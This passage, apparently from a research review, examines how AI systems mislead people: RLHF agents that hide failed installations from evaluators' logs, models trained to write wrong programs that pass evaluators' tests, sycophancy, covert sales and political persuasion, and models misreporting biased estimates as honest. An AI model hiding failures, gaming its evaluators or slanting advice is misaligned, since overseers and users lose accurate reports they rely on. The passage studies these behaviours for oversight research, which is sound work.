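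This reaches 70%, the accuracy under debate, when q is about 70%. Above that, a judge would do better with a single adviser than with a debate. A judge who believed everything the adviser said would also do better than under debate, because they would be right exactly as often as the adviser. Debate therefore has an advantage in these experiments only if the adviser is wrong at least three times in ten.

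Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, studied the more realistic case. They gave 192 people questions on law, medicine and the grammar of an invented language, with help from a language model that participants knew was right most of the time. When asked directly, the model had answered three of each person's four questions correctly. Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both possible answers, and then everyone could question it freely.

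Participants who saw only the model's side ended up 69% accurate, worse than the 75% they would have achieved by always accepting its answers. Those who read both arguments reached 73%, but the two groups' improvement didn't differ significantly. Seeing both sides made people less inclined to follow the model. In an analysis that Recchia and colleagues hadn't planned in advance, this helped on questions the model got wrong, but those were only a quarter of the total.

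These results weaken the case for debate as an everyday aid, but not for its main purpose, which is to catch an AI system when it is wrong. In earlier work by Akbir Khan and others, judges agreed more often with stronger consultants, who advise alone and argue for an assigned answer, and this made the judges less accurate. Judges became more accurate when two debaters became more persuasive, because skill makes a debater better at exposing a misleading opponent as well as at misleading the judge.

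There is little sign that debate makes people better at discounting biased messages in general. The session counts in the COVID-19 study suggest that about 51 of the 68 judges took part in both debate and consultancy, so largely the same people were much easier to mislead when no opponent was present. Carro and colleagues asked some judges about a related claim after a debate, and 58% answered correctly, which wasn't significantly better than guessing. Even if the judges had clearly done better, that would have shown that they had learned facts about the subject, not how to allow for a sender's motive.

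Disclosure is meant to improve the receiver's own inference. In the house experiment it did lead receivers to discount more, but by less than advisers increased their exaggeration. Competition mostly works by giving the receiver information she fails to infer herself. This can be more dependable because she doesn't need to know the size of the bias, but it protects her only while someone with the right evidence has a reason to share it. A person who asks one AI system a question and acts on the answer hears from no competing sender, so she has to discount for bias herself.

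## How training on human judgement rewards an AI for observers' mistakes

In the debate experiments, researchers told each AI adviser which answer to defend. Training can also give an AI system a reason to slant its messages. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of a system's outputs and say which is better. Developers use these choices to build a reward model, a program that predicts how people would judge any output, and then train the system to score as highly as possible on it. An output that looks better than it is therefore scores higher than it deserves, by an amount that depends on how well the people judging it interpret what they see.

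### Scoring what the evaluator sees

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses what RLHF produces when evaluators see only part of what a system did. Its main example is an agent that installs software by typing commands, while the evaluator reads a log of the results. The agent can suppress error messages by adding an instruction to a command, so a failed installation leaves nothing in the log.

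Let s be the full sequence of events and G(s) its true value to the evaluator. She sees only an observation O(s), forms beliefs about what happened, and values the sequence accordingly:

G_obs(s) = average of G(s′) over every sequence s′ that O(s) might reflect, weighted by her beliefs

A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. J is a policy's average true value, and J_obs is its average apparent value. Ordinary RLHF treats the evaluator's choices as if she had seen everything. Lang and colleagues prove that, with unlimited comparisons and no randomness in the observations, RLHF therefore selects the policy with the highest J_obs, which may not have the highest J. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026), which builds on their work, calls the difference J_obs − J the evaluation error.

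This theory represents the receiver's rationality through her beliefs. The proof allows any beliefs, sensible or not, but assumes they stay fixed as the agent's policy changes.

In the example, the agent should install graphics drivers and then CUDA, a package that runs calculations on graphics cards. The drivers are worth 1 point and CUDA another 10. A failed attempt at CUDA costs 5 points, or 6 if the agent hides it. When the log shows the drivers but doesn't mention CUDA, the evaluator can't tell whether the agent stopped there or hid a failure. Her suspicion is the probability she gives to a hidden failure. Lang and colleagues' formulas give these values for two of the cases they simulated:

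| Policy | True value (CUDA works 50% of the time) | Apparent value (suspicion 50%) | True value (CUDA works 10% of the time) | Apparent value (suspicion 90%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Try CUDA, show any failure | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Try CUDA, hide any failure | 3.0 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |
| Stop after the drivers | 1.0 | −2.0 | 1.0 | −4.4 |

When CUDA works half the time, the best policy is to try it and show any failure, but training selects the policy that hides failures. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation because the selected policy makes the evaluator overestimate it by more on average than the best policy would, which raises its apparent value.

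When CUDA rarely installs successfully, the agent should stop after installing the drivers. But a suspicious evaluator who sees no output from CUDA assumes the agent is hiding a failure, so training selects an agent that tries CUDA anyway and lets her see it fail. This is overjustification, in which a policy reduces the evaluator's underestimation but delivers less true value. Her beliefs end up perfectly accurate, but she is 3.5 points worse off. Lang and colleagues compare this to a PhD student who spends an entire weekly meeting proving how much work he has done, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

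Their main theorem says that these are the only two ways to go wrong. If training rejects the best policy for a worse one that looks better, the selected policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The proof is short. Let E⁺ be the average amount by which the evaluator overestimates and E⁻ the average amount by which she underestimates, so that

J_obs − J = E⁺ − E⁻

The selected policy looks better than the best policy but is worse, so its J_obs − J is larger. It must therefore have a larger E⁺ or a smaller E⁻.

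More suspicion would have prevented the deceptive inflation. With these payoffs, hiding failures stops benefiting the agent once the evaluator's suspicion passes 5/6, or 83%. If she knew that this agent always tries CUDA, she would be certain, by the logic of unraveling, that a log without CUDA concealed a failure, and the agent would lose a point by hiding it.

Silence often has an innocent explanation, though. In another of Lang and colleagues' examples, an installation produces a message only if it fails. An evaluator who is 90% sure that silence means success then rewards the agent for skipping the installation. If she is only 10% sure, training selects an agent that proves it did the work by producing a long log she doesn't want.

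### What a blank log is worth

In an appendix, Lang and colleagues consider an evaluator who knows the agent's policy and environment exactly and applies Bayes' rule without error. For her, J_obs equals J for any policy. This applies the averaging rule for rational receivers to an AI system's score, so no policy can raise its average score by managing what she sees. She could even score a policy correctly without seeing any logs, by calculating its expected value. They call this case unrealistic, and none of their other results depends on it.

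An invented example shows the limits of such an evaluator's protection. Suppose that half of an agent's installations succeed. A success leaves an entry in the log 80% of the time, and the agent hides every failure. Out of 100 installations, 40 leave a record of success and 60 leave a blank log. Ten of the blank logs come from successes and 50 from failures.

A rational observer who knows this reads a blank log as a success with probability 10/60, or 1/6. Her average belief is

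0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 1/6 = 0.5

which is the true success rate. A naive observer stays at 1/2 when the log is blank, so her average belief is

0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 1/2 = 0.7

Suppose the agent's score for each installation is the observer's belief that it succeeded. A failure that the agent shows scores 0, while a hidden one scores 1/6 with the rational observer and 1/2 with the naive one. Hiding a failure raises the agent's score with both observers, but only the naive observer is systematically wrong.

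It may seem odd that hiding pays against someone whose average belief the agent can't change. The explanation is that each hidden failure gains from her current reading of blank logs, while the cost falls on all blank logs together, because she will trust them less once she learns what the agent does:

| Share of failures hidden | Rational reading of a blank log | Rational observer's average belief | Naive observer's average belief |
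|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 50% | 45% |
| 10% | 67% | 50% | 47.5% |
| 50% | 29% | 50% | 57.5% |
| 100% | 17% | 50% | 70% |

In every row, a hidden failure scores higher than a visible one. Training that scores one installation at a time therefore pushes the agent towards the bottom row, even if the rational observer updates her reading at each step. This is signal jamming, the same trap that Stein's managers are in. The agent ends up with the same average score as if it had shown every failure, but the observer, who could once identify every failure, now can't tell 10 successes from 50 failures.

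With the naive observer, hiding failures raises the agent's average score from 45% to 70% without producing any more successes. It also weakens the reward for doing the job properly. A successful installation scores 90% with her on average. Turning a failure into a success raises the score by 90 points if the agent shows its failures, but by only 40 if it hides them.

If a share α of the audience is naive, the average belief is 0.5 + 0.2α, so the average error shrinks as more observers become sophisticated. This differs from the b/α result for exaggeration, where the sender offsets a smaller naive share by exaggerating more. An agent that already hides every failure can't do the same, because it has no more failures to hide.

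### Why evaluators rarely know the policy

An evaluator can interpret a blank log correctly only if she knows how often the agent hides its failures. That is hard to learn in RLHF, where she sees two outputs and picks one, because a single blank log looks the same whether the agent hides all of its failures or none. She would have to check what happened in a large sample of cases, but evaluators see only part of what happened.

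Even an evaluator who had done this would find her knowledge going out of date. Suppose that evaluators judge an early version of the agent, which hides 10% of its failures, and correctly read a blank log as a success with probability 67%. The reward model learns this figure. Developers then train the agent against the reward model, and since a hidden failure now scores 67% and a visible one scores nothing, the agent learns to hide them all. The reward model's average score rises to

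0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.67 = 0.8

although only half of the installations succeed. That is a bigger error than the naive observer's, and it comes from evaluators who made no mistake when they gave their judgements. If they looked again and learned how the agent now behaves, they would read its blank logs correctly and nobody would be misled. But the agent would already have learned to hide its failures, and anyone new to it might still take a blank log at face value.

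A system's honesty can change during training in ways that are harder to spot. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) compared versions of a model saved early and late in training, and found that the later version's decision to lie depended much more on what it believed its grader would reward. Experience with the early version would be a poor guide to when to trust the later one.

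In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) prove that an observer who knows the situation and the assistant's policy can form calibrated beliefs, meaning that things she considers 70% likely happen 70% of the time. If the policy changes between rounds, she also needs to know the rule for how it changes. She doesn't need to know the exact policy if she starts with well-calibrated probabilities over the policies the assistant might have. This holds even when the assistant suppresses what she sees. Suppression makes her less certain but doesn't bias her beliefs, which is why Emmons and colleagues call it "interference" rather than "deception".

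Few people who rate AI outputs know any of these things. One response is to have the training algorithm account for their mistakes. An algorithm given information about what an evaluator saw and how she interpreted it could treat her approval as approval of what she believed had happened. If she praised a blank log because she thought it meant success, the algorithm would reward success, not hiding information. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) develops this approach.

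Lang and colleagues tested the corrected version of RLHF on simulated evaluators whose beliefs the algorithm knew exactly. In three of four cases where ordinary RLHF chose the wrong policy, the corrected version found the best one, though they attribute one of the three successes to luck. It failed in the CUDA example, where a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent suppressed error messages. The algorithm could therefore learn from the evaluator's choices only how much she valued the two kinds of success on average. If it wrongly concluded that she placed a very high value on successes with error messages suppressed, that conclusion would still fit her choices perfectly, and the agent would go on hiding failures.

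Real evaluators' beliefs are also much harder to specify than simulated ones. Lang and colleagues prove that small mistakes about an evaluator's beliefs lead to only small mistakes about what she wants, provided that her choices would be enough to determine what she wants if her beliefs were specified correctly.

### When hiding information is harmless

An RLHF agent gains from a blank log because its score depends on what the evaluator believes. Emmons and colleagues study an assistant that instead shares the human's goals, although only she knows exactly what they are. Its reward depends on how well things turn out for her, so her false beliefs help it only if they lead her to better decisions.

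This can reverse the lesson of the installation example. Suppose CUDA installs correctly half the time on a machine that keeps no log by default. The human decides whether to run an experiment, which gains 1 point if CUDA works and loses 2 if it doesn't. Without a log, running it would lose half a point on average, so she doesn't run it and scores zero. With a log, she runs it only when CUDA works and gains half a point on average. The assistant therefore does best by turning on logging before it starts, which reveals its failures.

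An assistant that shares her goals may still have reason to hide things. Emmons and colleagues say an action interferes with observations if it gives the human a less informative view than another action with otherwise identical effects. They say she observes naively if her behaviour would be a best response to an assistant that never interferes. If a thermometer reads 37 degrees, for example, she acts as if the temperature is 37 degrees, without asking whether the assistant had a reason to show her that number. She may otherwise be perfectly rational.

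In one of the paper's examples, a user asks an AI assistant for a list of the CUDA versions available to install. Only some of them work with her other software, and only the assistant knows which. It can't tell her, but it can remove items from the list. Its best policy is to remove every version that won't work, so that any version she picks is compatible. If she takes the list at face value, she wrongly concludes that the missing versions aren't available, but this does her no harm because she wouldn't have wanted them. If she knows the assistant's policy, she can infer from the shortened list which versions work, which she couldn't have done from the full list.

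Her naivety is harmless here only because the assistant has the same goal as she does. If the assistant earned a commission on one version, it could remove all the others, and she would install that version just as readily.

Emmons and colleagues prove that an assistant that could tell her everything it knows would never need to shorten the list. They doubt this solves the problem in practice, because reading explanations takes time and people can misunderstand them.

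An assistant may also interfere to learn what she wants. Suppose it will later have to choose a computer for her and doesn't know whether she prefers machines built for graphics processors or ordinary processors. She is now choosing between two ordinary machines, so her choice won't reveal this preference. If the assistant makes one of them look like a graphics machine, her choice will show which kind she prefers. The assistant deliberately gives her a false belief, though for her later benefit. It would have no reason to do so if she could tell it her preference.

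Human irrationality provides a further reason, even when neither side knows anything the other doesn't. Emmons and colleagues use a standard model in which people choose the better of two options more reliably when the difference between them is larger:

chance of choosing the better option = 1 / (1 + e^(−difference in expected value))

Suppose she has to choose between two settings for a command. The worse setting is worth 0 and the better one is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability. The full manual says which is better and by how much, while a short summary says only which is better. The formula gives these results:

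| What she reads | Difference she sees | Chance of choosing correctly | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | 4 | 98% | 3.93 |
| Manual, better setting worth 1 | 1 | 73% | 0.73 |
| Manual, better setting worth 7 | 7 | 99.9% | 6.99 |

She gets 3.86 on average with the manual, slightly less than with the summary, so an assistant acting in her interests would withhold the manual. Her beliefs are correct in both cases, and she does worse with the manual only because she acts on those beliefs unreliably. The summary's advantage is small and depends on the assumption that people make more mistakes when less is at stake.

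In a simulation with five products, Emmons and colleagues varied how reliably the human chose. When she chose almost at random, the assistant did best by hiding four of the five, which in effect made the choice for her. As she became more reliable, hiding products did more harm, because she knew things about them that the assistant didn't.

So an observer who finds that an assistant has left something out can't conclude that it meant to mislead her. To tell a helpful omission from a harmful one, she would need to know what the assistant's training rewards.

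### The early test with real evaluators

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training a language model on approval makes people judge its output less accurately. They trained small models on two tasks. In one, the model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a computer program.

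Thirty-five people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to judge each answer. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests on it. They earned more for correct judgements. Nobody told them whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF, so they couldn't treat the trained version with extra suspicion.

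For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models. One imitated people's judgements of answers to this kind of question, and the other imitated users' general preferences between chatbots:

| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in outputs that evaluators approved | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate, before and after | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
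| Wrong outputs that evaluators approved, before and after | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

RLHF barely changed how often the models were right. But evaluators' false positive rate, the share of wrong outputs they accepted as correct, rose by 24.1 percentage points on the reading task with the task-specific reward and by 18.3 points on programming. With the task-specific reward, evaluators ended up doing worse than chance.

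The programming task shows how training can target evaluators' habits. In a pilot study, evaluators checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing the benchmark's two simplest tests, as a stand-in for human approval. After training, the model's wrong programs could pass every test that evaluators wrote, although the model had never seen those tests. One such program passed only 27% of the full benchmark tests. The untrained model's attempt at the same problem passed 58%, but typically failed the first test an evaluator tried. The trained model's programs were also harder to read, which made evaluators more dependent on their tests.

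Evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so carelessness doesn't explain the result. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the models became more accurate, and their wrong outputs misled people far less often.

Later work casts doubt on the size of the effect, especially on the reading task. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined the code and found that the reward models never saw the passage the question was about. The model being trained saw only the beginning of the passage, which wasn't enough to work out the answer in about 86% to 88% of cases. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training, the model ended up giving the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

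They then reran the version with the general reward, using a newer model and giving both it and the reward model the full passage. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the model no longer gained reward while becoming less accurate. With the shortened passages, the newer model's accuracy hardly rose above chance, but it didn't fall as the reward rose either, so the missing text can't fully explain the original result.

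In a reply printed in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, a forum version of the critique, Wen and colleagues say they deliberately withheld the passage from the task-specific reward model because real evaluators don't have time to check a long document. They add that many companies also shorten texts to save computing power.

Without the passage, the reward model could reward only how convincing an argument sounded, and the model being trained couldn't improve by finding the right answer, so persuasion was almost the only way to score better. The reading experiment shows what happens when neither the judge nor the system can find out the truth, an extreme case of Lang and colleagues' theory. It is much weaker evidence about training in which the system can find the right answer and the judge can recognise it, because being right may then be the easiest way to win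 approval.

The programming result has held up better, partly because nobody has retested it. Chandna and colleagues found that the study's code cut short about a third of the problem descriptions, but they would be somewhat surprised if such flaws explained most of the effect. They didn't repeat the study with human evaluators for either task. They also don't dispute that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. They say this has already happened in commercial systems trained on ratings from ordinary users rather than from people developers employ to check outputs.

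In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), RLHF increased the share of answers with a perfect satisfaction rating by 48%, to more than 80%. In a set of tests called Marketplace, it also increased empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (using true statements to mislead). *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses how people's preferences between answers can bias a reward model, and then the system trained on it, towards agreeing uncritically with the user. These studies show that training on approval can make messages more slanted, but not how much false belief those messages cause.

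## Whether people discount what AI systems tell them

How much an AI system's slanted messages mislead people depends on how people respond to them. Experiments measure changes in what people believe, changes in what they do, and errors, which are gaps between what they end up believing or choosing and what is true or best for them. Most studies of AI persuasion measure belief or behaviour but not error, so a large shift could mean that people discounted the system's bias too little, or that the system gave them good reasons to change their minds.

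### Sponsored books

Shopping offers a clear test because researchers can set the AI adviser's incentives. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 American e-book readers to choose a book to receive from a catalogue of 5,495. The researchers randomly designated a fifth of the books participants saw as "sponsored".

Some readers used an ordinary search page that listed sponsored books first. The rest talked to a chatbot running on one of five leading models, such as GPT-5.2 or Claude Opus 4.5. One version of the chatbot also put sponsored books first but described every book neutrally. The other three were instructed to steer readers towards sponsored books. One of these showed a warning and "Sponsored" labels, and another was also instructed to hide what it was doing.

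| Version | Readers who chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Neutral chatbot, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Persuading chatbot | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Persuading chatbot, with warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Persuading chatbot that hides its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Readers who picked at random would have chosen a sponsored book 20% of the time. Putting the sponsored books first made little difference, even in a chat, so people's choices changed mainly because the models were told to persuade them. The five models were about equally persuasive.

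After the task, the researchers asked readers whether the system had steered them and, if so, towards which books. A reader's detection score is the share of the books they named that were sponsored, or zero if they noticed no steering. With the unlabelled persuading chatbot, only 22.3% of readers noticed any steering, but 80.1% of the books those readers named were sponsored, which gives the average score of 17.9%. Readers who saw the labels in the labelled version but didn't think the chatbot was biased also scored zero, so that version's score of 35.1% doesn't mean that almost two-thirds of readers missed the labels.

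Sponsored choices were 5.7 points lower with the warning and labels, but that difference could easily be due to chance. By a rough calculation, the true effect could be anything from a 12-point fall to a 1-point rise. The researchers also ran the labelled version a few weeks after the unlabelled one, so other changes over that time may have affected the result.

The chatbot rarely lied, and demonstrably false praise was only three percentage points more common for sponsored books than for others. More often, it praised sponsored books warmly and linked them to the reader's tastes, while giving the others a caveat or a flat, brief description. Readers were most likely to choose a sponsored book when the chatbot cast doubt on the alternatives or barely described them.

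That is only a correlation, but it may explain why the labels helped so little. A reader who sees a label can discount the chatbot's praise for that book, but she still learns nothing about a book the chatbot hardly described. The researchers had also asked readers not to look the books up elsewhere.

Fewer readers chose a sponsored book when the chatbot hid its intent than when they saw a warning, because hiding it meant using persuasive techniques less. A company seeking a single sale would therefore do better to persuade openly. Secrecy might be more profitable over many sales if customers who notice they are being steered stop coming back, but the study could not test this because each reader shopped only once.

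### Whether the readers chose badly

Some readers may have lost little or nothing by following the chatbot's advice, even if it changed which book they chose. Sponsorship was random, so sponsored books were on average as good as the rest, and the chatbot's search tool had already matched all the books it offered to the reader's request.

To measure how much readers valued their choices, Salvi and colleagues offered them $1 instead of the book. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no significant difference between versions. The researchers conclude that the chatbot produced real conviction, since people who had merely given in to it would have taken the money.

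But the offer has readers compare the book with a dollar, not with the book they would otherwise have chosen. Someone who values a sponsored book at $2 and her own favourite at $3 would keep either one, so the test would not detect her loss from ending up with the sponsored book. The chatbot's praise could also have made a worse book seem worth keeping. And since most readers preferred $1 to a book from a catalogue with an average price of $7.40, they may not have cared much which book they chose.

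The researchers then told readers which books were sponsored and repeated the offer. The share who kept their book fell by about five percentage points in all three persuasion versions, so roughly one in seven of those who had kept it changed their minds. The share also fell by 3.2 points with the neutral chatbot, which had given readers no inflated praise to correct, so annoyance probably explains part of the drop. Most readers who had kept their book did so again, knowing whether it was sponsored but not whether they would have liked another one more.

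### Political opinions and donations

AI systems can also change political opinions. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared leading models with skilled human persuaders in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In most conversations, the persuader argued for a position on UK policy, and people rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after. Debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition raised agreement by 8.3 points more than a neutral chat did, and the AI models raised it by about 13.

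Coaching the debaters with the AI that had beaten them didn't close the gap. The gap closed only when the researchers limited the AI to messages of human length, sent at human typing speed, which cut its checkable claims from about 37 to about 12 per conversation. Across all groups of persuaders, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did.

Agreement with a policy has no correct value, so these shifts aren't errors. But people seemed largely unable to tell true claims from false ones. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate correlated at only 0.05 with people's sense that the persuader had lied. A sophisticated receiver would also give no weight to the number of claims alone. If a system can produce 37 claims for whichever side it has to argue, hearing 37 for one side is no evidence for that side beyond what the claims themselves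 establish.

The researchers also measured behaviour by letting people give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or a professional fundraiser. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised donations by 21 pence and the fundraisers by 7 pence. Whether giving more was a mistake depends on the donor's values.

When the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on policy opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Its effect on a new donation decision was no longer detectable after about four and a half months.

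These people had signed up for paid conversations, whereas Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, studied everyday use. They gave 3,160 people a chatbot for eight weeks. Some people's chatbots covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. Others used an ordinary chatbot, and some of these had one openly persuasive conversation afterwards. Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy, while the single open conversation moved it by 21.

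If the policy seldom came up, users had few arguments to resist, so the small effect doesn't show that they saw through the covert ones. The large effect is also compatible with people discounting an obvious motive, because a good argument can justify changing one's mind whoever makes it. But the comparison matters for estimates of real-world influence. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force anyone into an openly persuasive conversation.

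Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, likewise argues that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them once they are listening. He cites an estimate that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. That is a much smaller advantage than the conversation experiments might suggest. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, finds no evidence that AI's success at persuading people in studies has carried over to the real world.

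This argument is weaker when people choose to ask an AI system a question. Someone who asks a chatbot which book to buy has already given it her attention.

Trusting an adviser doesn't always mean acting differently. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, asked people how they would split a £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant and some with nobody. Participants rated the AI as much more trustworthy than the human advisers, but average donations didn't differ significantly between the groups. They were £25.80 after AI advice, £28.30 after human advice and £30.40 with no advice.

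With about 140 people in each group, the study could have missed a moderate effect. By a rough calculation, AI advice could have reduced donations by up to £10 or raised them by up to £1, compared with no advice. Neither kind of adviser was instructed to push donations up or down, and the amounts they did suggest averaged about £36 or £37 for both kinds. The study therefore can't show whether people would discount a biased adviser, though it does show that high ratings for trustworthiness don't necessarily lead to influence.

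However, the more an adviser seemed to agree with people, the less manipulative they thought it was. This reason for trusting an adviser may be a problem, since an AI system that has learned to agree with users because they reward agreement could also seem less manipulative to them.

### When the AI argues for something false

Researchers need questions with known answers to measure error. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026), Costello, Pelrine and colleagues had 3,996 Americans talk with an AI system about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. The researchers told the system either to argue against the theory or to promote it, and allowed it to lie.

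The AI could substantially lower or raise people's belief in a conspiracy theory, and the researchers found no consistent sign that it was more persuasive when arguing for the truth. People who heard the case for a conspiracy theory rated the AI as more informative, and trusted AI more afterwards, than those who heard the case against. These results are direct evidence that an AI system can cause systematic errors in people's beliefs.

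The false beliefs had less effect on behaviour. When people wrote mock social media posts after the conversation, arguments against the conspiracy theory strongly affected what they wrote, but arguments for it had little effect. Later corrections reversed the rise in belief. When the researchers told the AI to use only accurate information, it became much less effective at promoting conspiracy theories, so people's credulity mattered less when the sender had to be honest.

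People can also give up correct answers they were sure of. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports an experiment in which an AI assistant argued for the wrong answer to questions people had already answered with an average confidence of 95%. They ended up agreeing with the assistant 29% of the time. In another experiment, a conversation with the assistant persuaded people 42% of the time, compared with 17% for a hint they could only read.

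Like the consultancy experiments, both studies made the AI argue for false claims far more often than an ordinary assistant would. So they show that people are vulnerable to a misleading AI system, but they don't measure how often AI misleads people who use it in daily life.

### What warnings change

The book experiment suggests that warnings do little, but warnings about political persuasion have worked better. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults talk to the same persuasive chatbot about a policy. One group saw no notice, another saw a prominent label identifying the chatbot as AI, and a third saw the label and the chatbot's actual instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to hide its aim.

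Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, tested a shorter, more general warning on 3,208 Americans. It explained that people can instruct AI systems to persuade and that these systems may present information selectively. Both experiments measured changes in opinion, so neither shows whether its warning brought people closer to the truth.

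Other researchers have tested warnings about an AI that was trying to correct a false belief. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, had 2,144 Americans talk with ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held, and told some of them that ChatGPT was biased against their political party. *Just the Facts* (2026) describes an experiment in which an AI argued against conspiracy theories that participants believed. Some participants learned beforehand that the AI would try to persuade them.

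| Experiment | Warning | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | The chatbot is an AI | Opinion moved 13.1 points, against 12.6 with no warning |
| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | The same, plus its aim and instructions | Opinion moved 6.3 points |
| Orchinik and Rand | AI can persuade and select information | Opinion moved 48% less |
| DiGiuseppe and Robison | The AI is biased against your party | Misconceptions shrank 28% less |
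| *Just the Facts* | The AI will try to persuade you | Conspiracy belief fell 9.1 points, not detectably less than without the warning |

The label identifying the chatbot as AI made no difference because at least 98% of each group, including those who saw no label, knew they were talking to an AI. Since August 2026, European Union law has required companies to make sure users know when they are talking to a chatbot. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr argue that regulators also need to address the chatbot's purpose.

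Specific warnings weren't always better than general ones. In one of their two experiments, Orchinik and Rand also told some people which side the AI would take, but this made no significant difference. People could probably tell which side it was on from the conversation.

These warnings may have worked better than the labels on books because people already had opinions about the policies. Someone who doubts a chatbot's case for more housing can fall back on her earlier view, but a reader choosing among unfamiliar books has only the chatbot's descriptions to judge them by.

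Halving an AI system's influence may not be the right amount of discounting. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, people who discounted the AI more kept more of their error. The people in *Just the Facts* did better because they knew the AI's motive but still responded to its evidence. A warning about persuasion may leave people willing to judge the arguments, while a claim that the AI is hostile to their side gives them a reason to reject whatever it says.

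A better test of a warning would pair it with both accurate and inaccurate arguments and check whether it reduces the influence of the inaccurate ones more. Orchinik and Rand call for such research. Their warning didn't significantly reduce people's general trust in AI, which suggests that it didn't simply make people suspicious of everything.

### Biases that nobody has disclosed

All these warnings assume that someone knows about the bias, but biases that arise in training may be unknown. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) looked for cases in which a model's own preferences influence its answers without the user's knowledge. They use "preferences" to mean consistent patterns, such as favouring good causes or the company that made the model.

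In one test, researchers asked models to estimate how many spots all the world's giraffes have. The prompt added that the user would donate to a good cause if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold and to a bad cause if it fell on the other. The researchers then swapped the two sides and compared the answers. Most models' estimates leaned towards the side that would benefit the good cause.

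In one example, the good cause would get the money if the estimate was below 40 million. According to a summary of its reasoning, Claude Opus 4.6 first estimated 54 million, then revised this to 48 million, 41 million and finally 36 million, while repeatedly describing its estimates as honest and unaffected by the bet. A user who read the whole summary might notice the estimates falling, but one who trusted those descriptions would believe that the answer was unbiased.

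In a more realistic test, AI models estimated the probability that an AI investment bubble would burst. Claude models gave a lower probability when the user was thinking of investing in Anthropic, which makes them, than in OpenAI. Their answers often mentioned a conflict of interest but rarely acknowledged that it had affected the estimate. OpenAI's models showed no such bias, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was slightly biased against Google. So a user who assumed that every AI system favours its maker would adjust Claude's answer in the right direction, but would adjust OpenAI's unnecessarily and Gemini's in the wrong direction.

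The tests in developers' published reports on new models had not caught these biases. A user is even less likely to find them, because she sees one answer and can't compare it with the answer to a slightly different question. Many of the biases were small, and some of the tasks were artificial. The study had no human participants, so it shows that the messages were biased but not how much error they would cause.

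A small bias can matter when many people use the same system. Suppose 1,000 investors each ask a different human adviser for the chance of a crash. Half the advisers overstate it by ten points and half understate it by ten, so the investors' average belief is right. If they all ask one AI system that understates the chance by three points, each investor is closer to the truth, but their average belief is three points too low. Share prices and elections may depend on that average. Even rational investors could make this mistake, for the same reason as the patients with a paid doctor.

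An AI system can also adapt its wording to each user, which makes it harder for users to learn what a typical slanted message looks like. In the book experiment, readers were more likely to choose a sponsored book when the chatbot linked it to their own tastes. But tailoring may not be the main source of AI's influence. Simon describes a study of more than 42,000 people in the UK in which tailoring arguments to people's attitudes and backgrounds made them only slightly more persuasive, while including more facts made them much more so.

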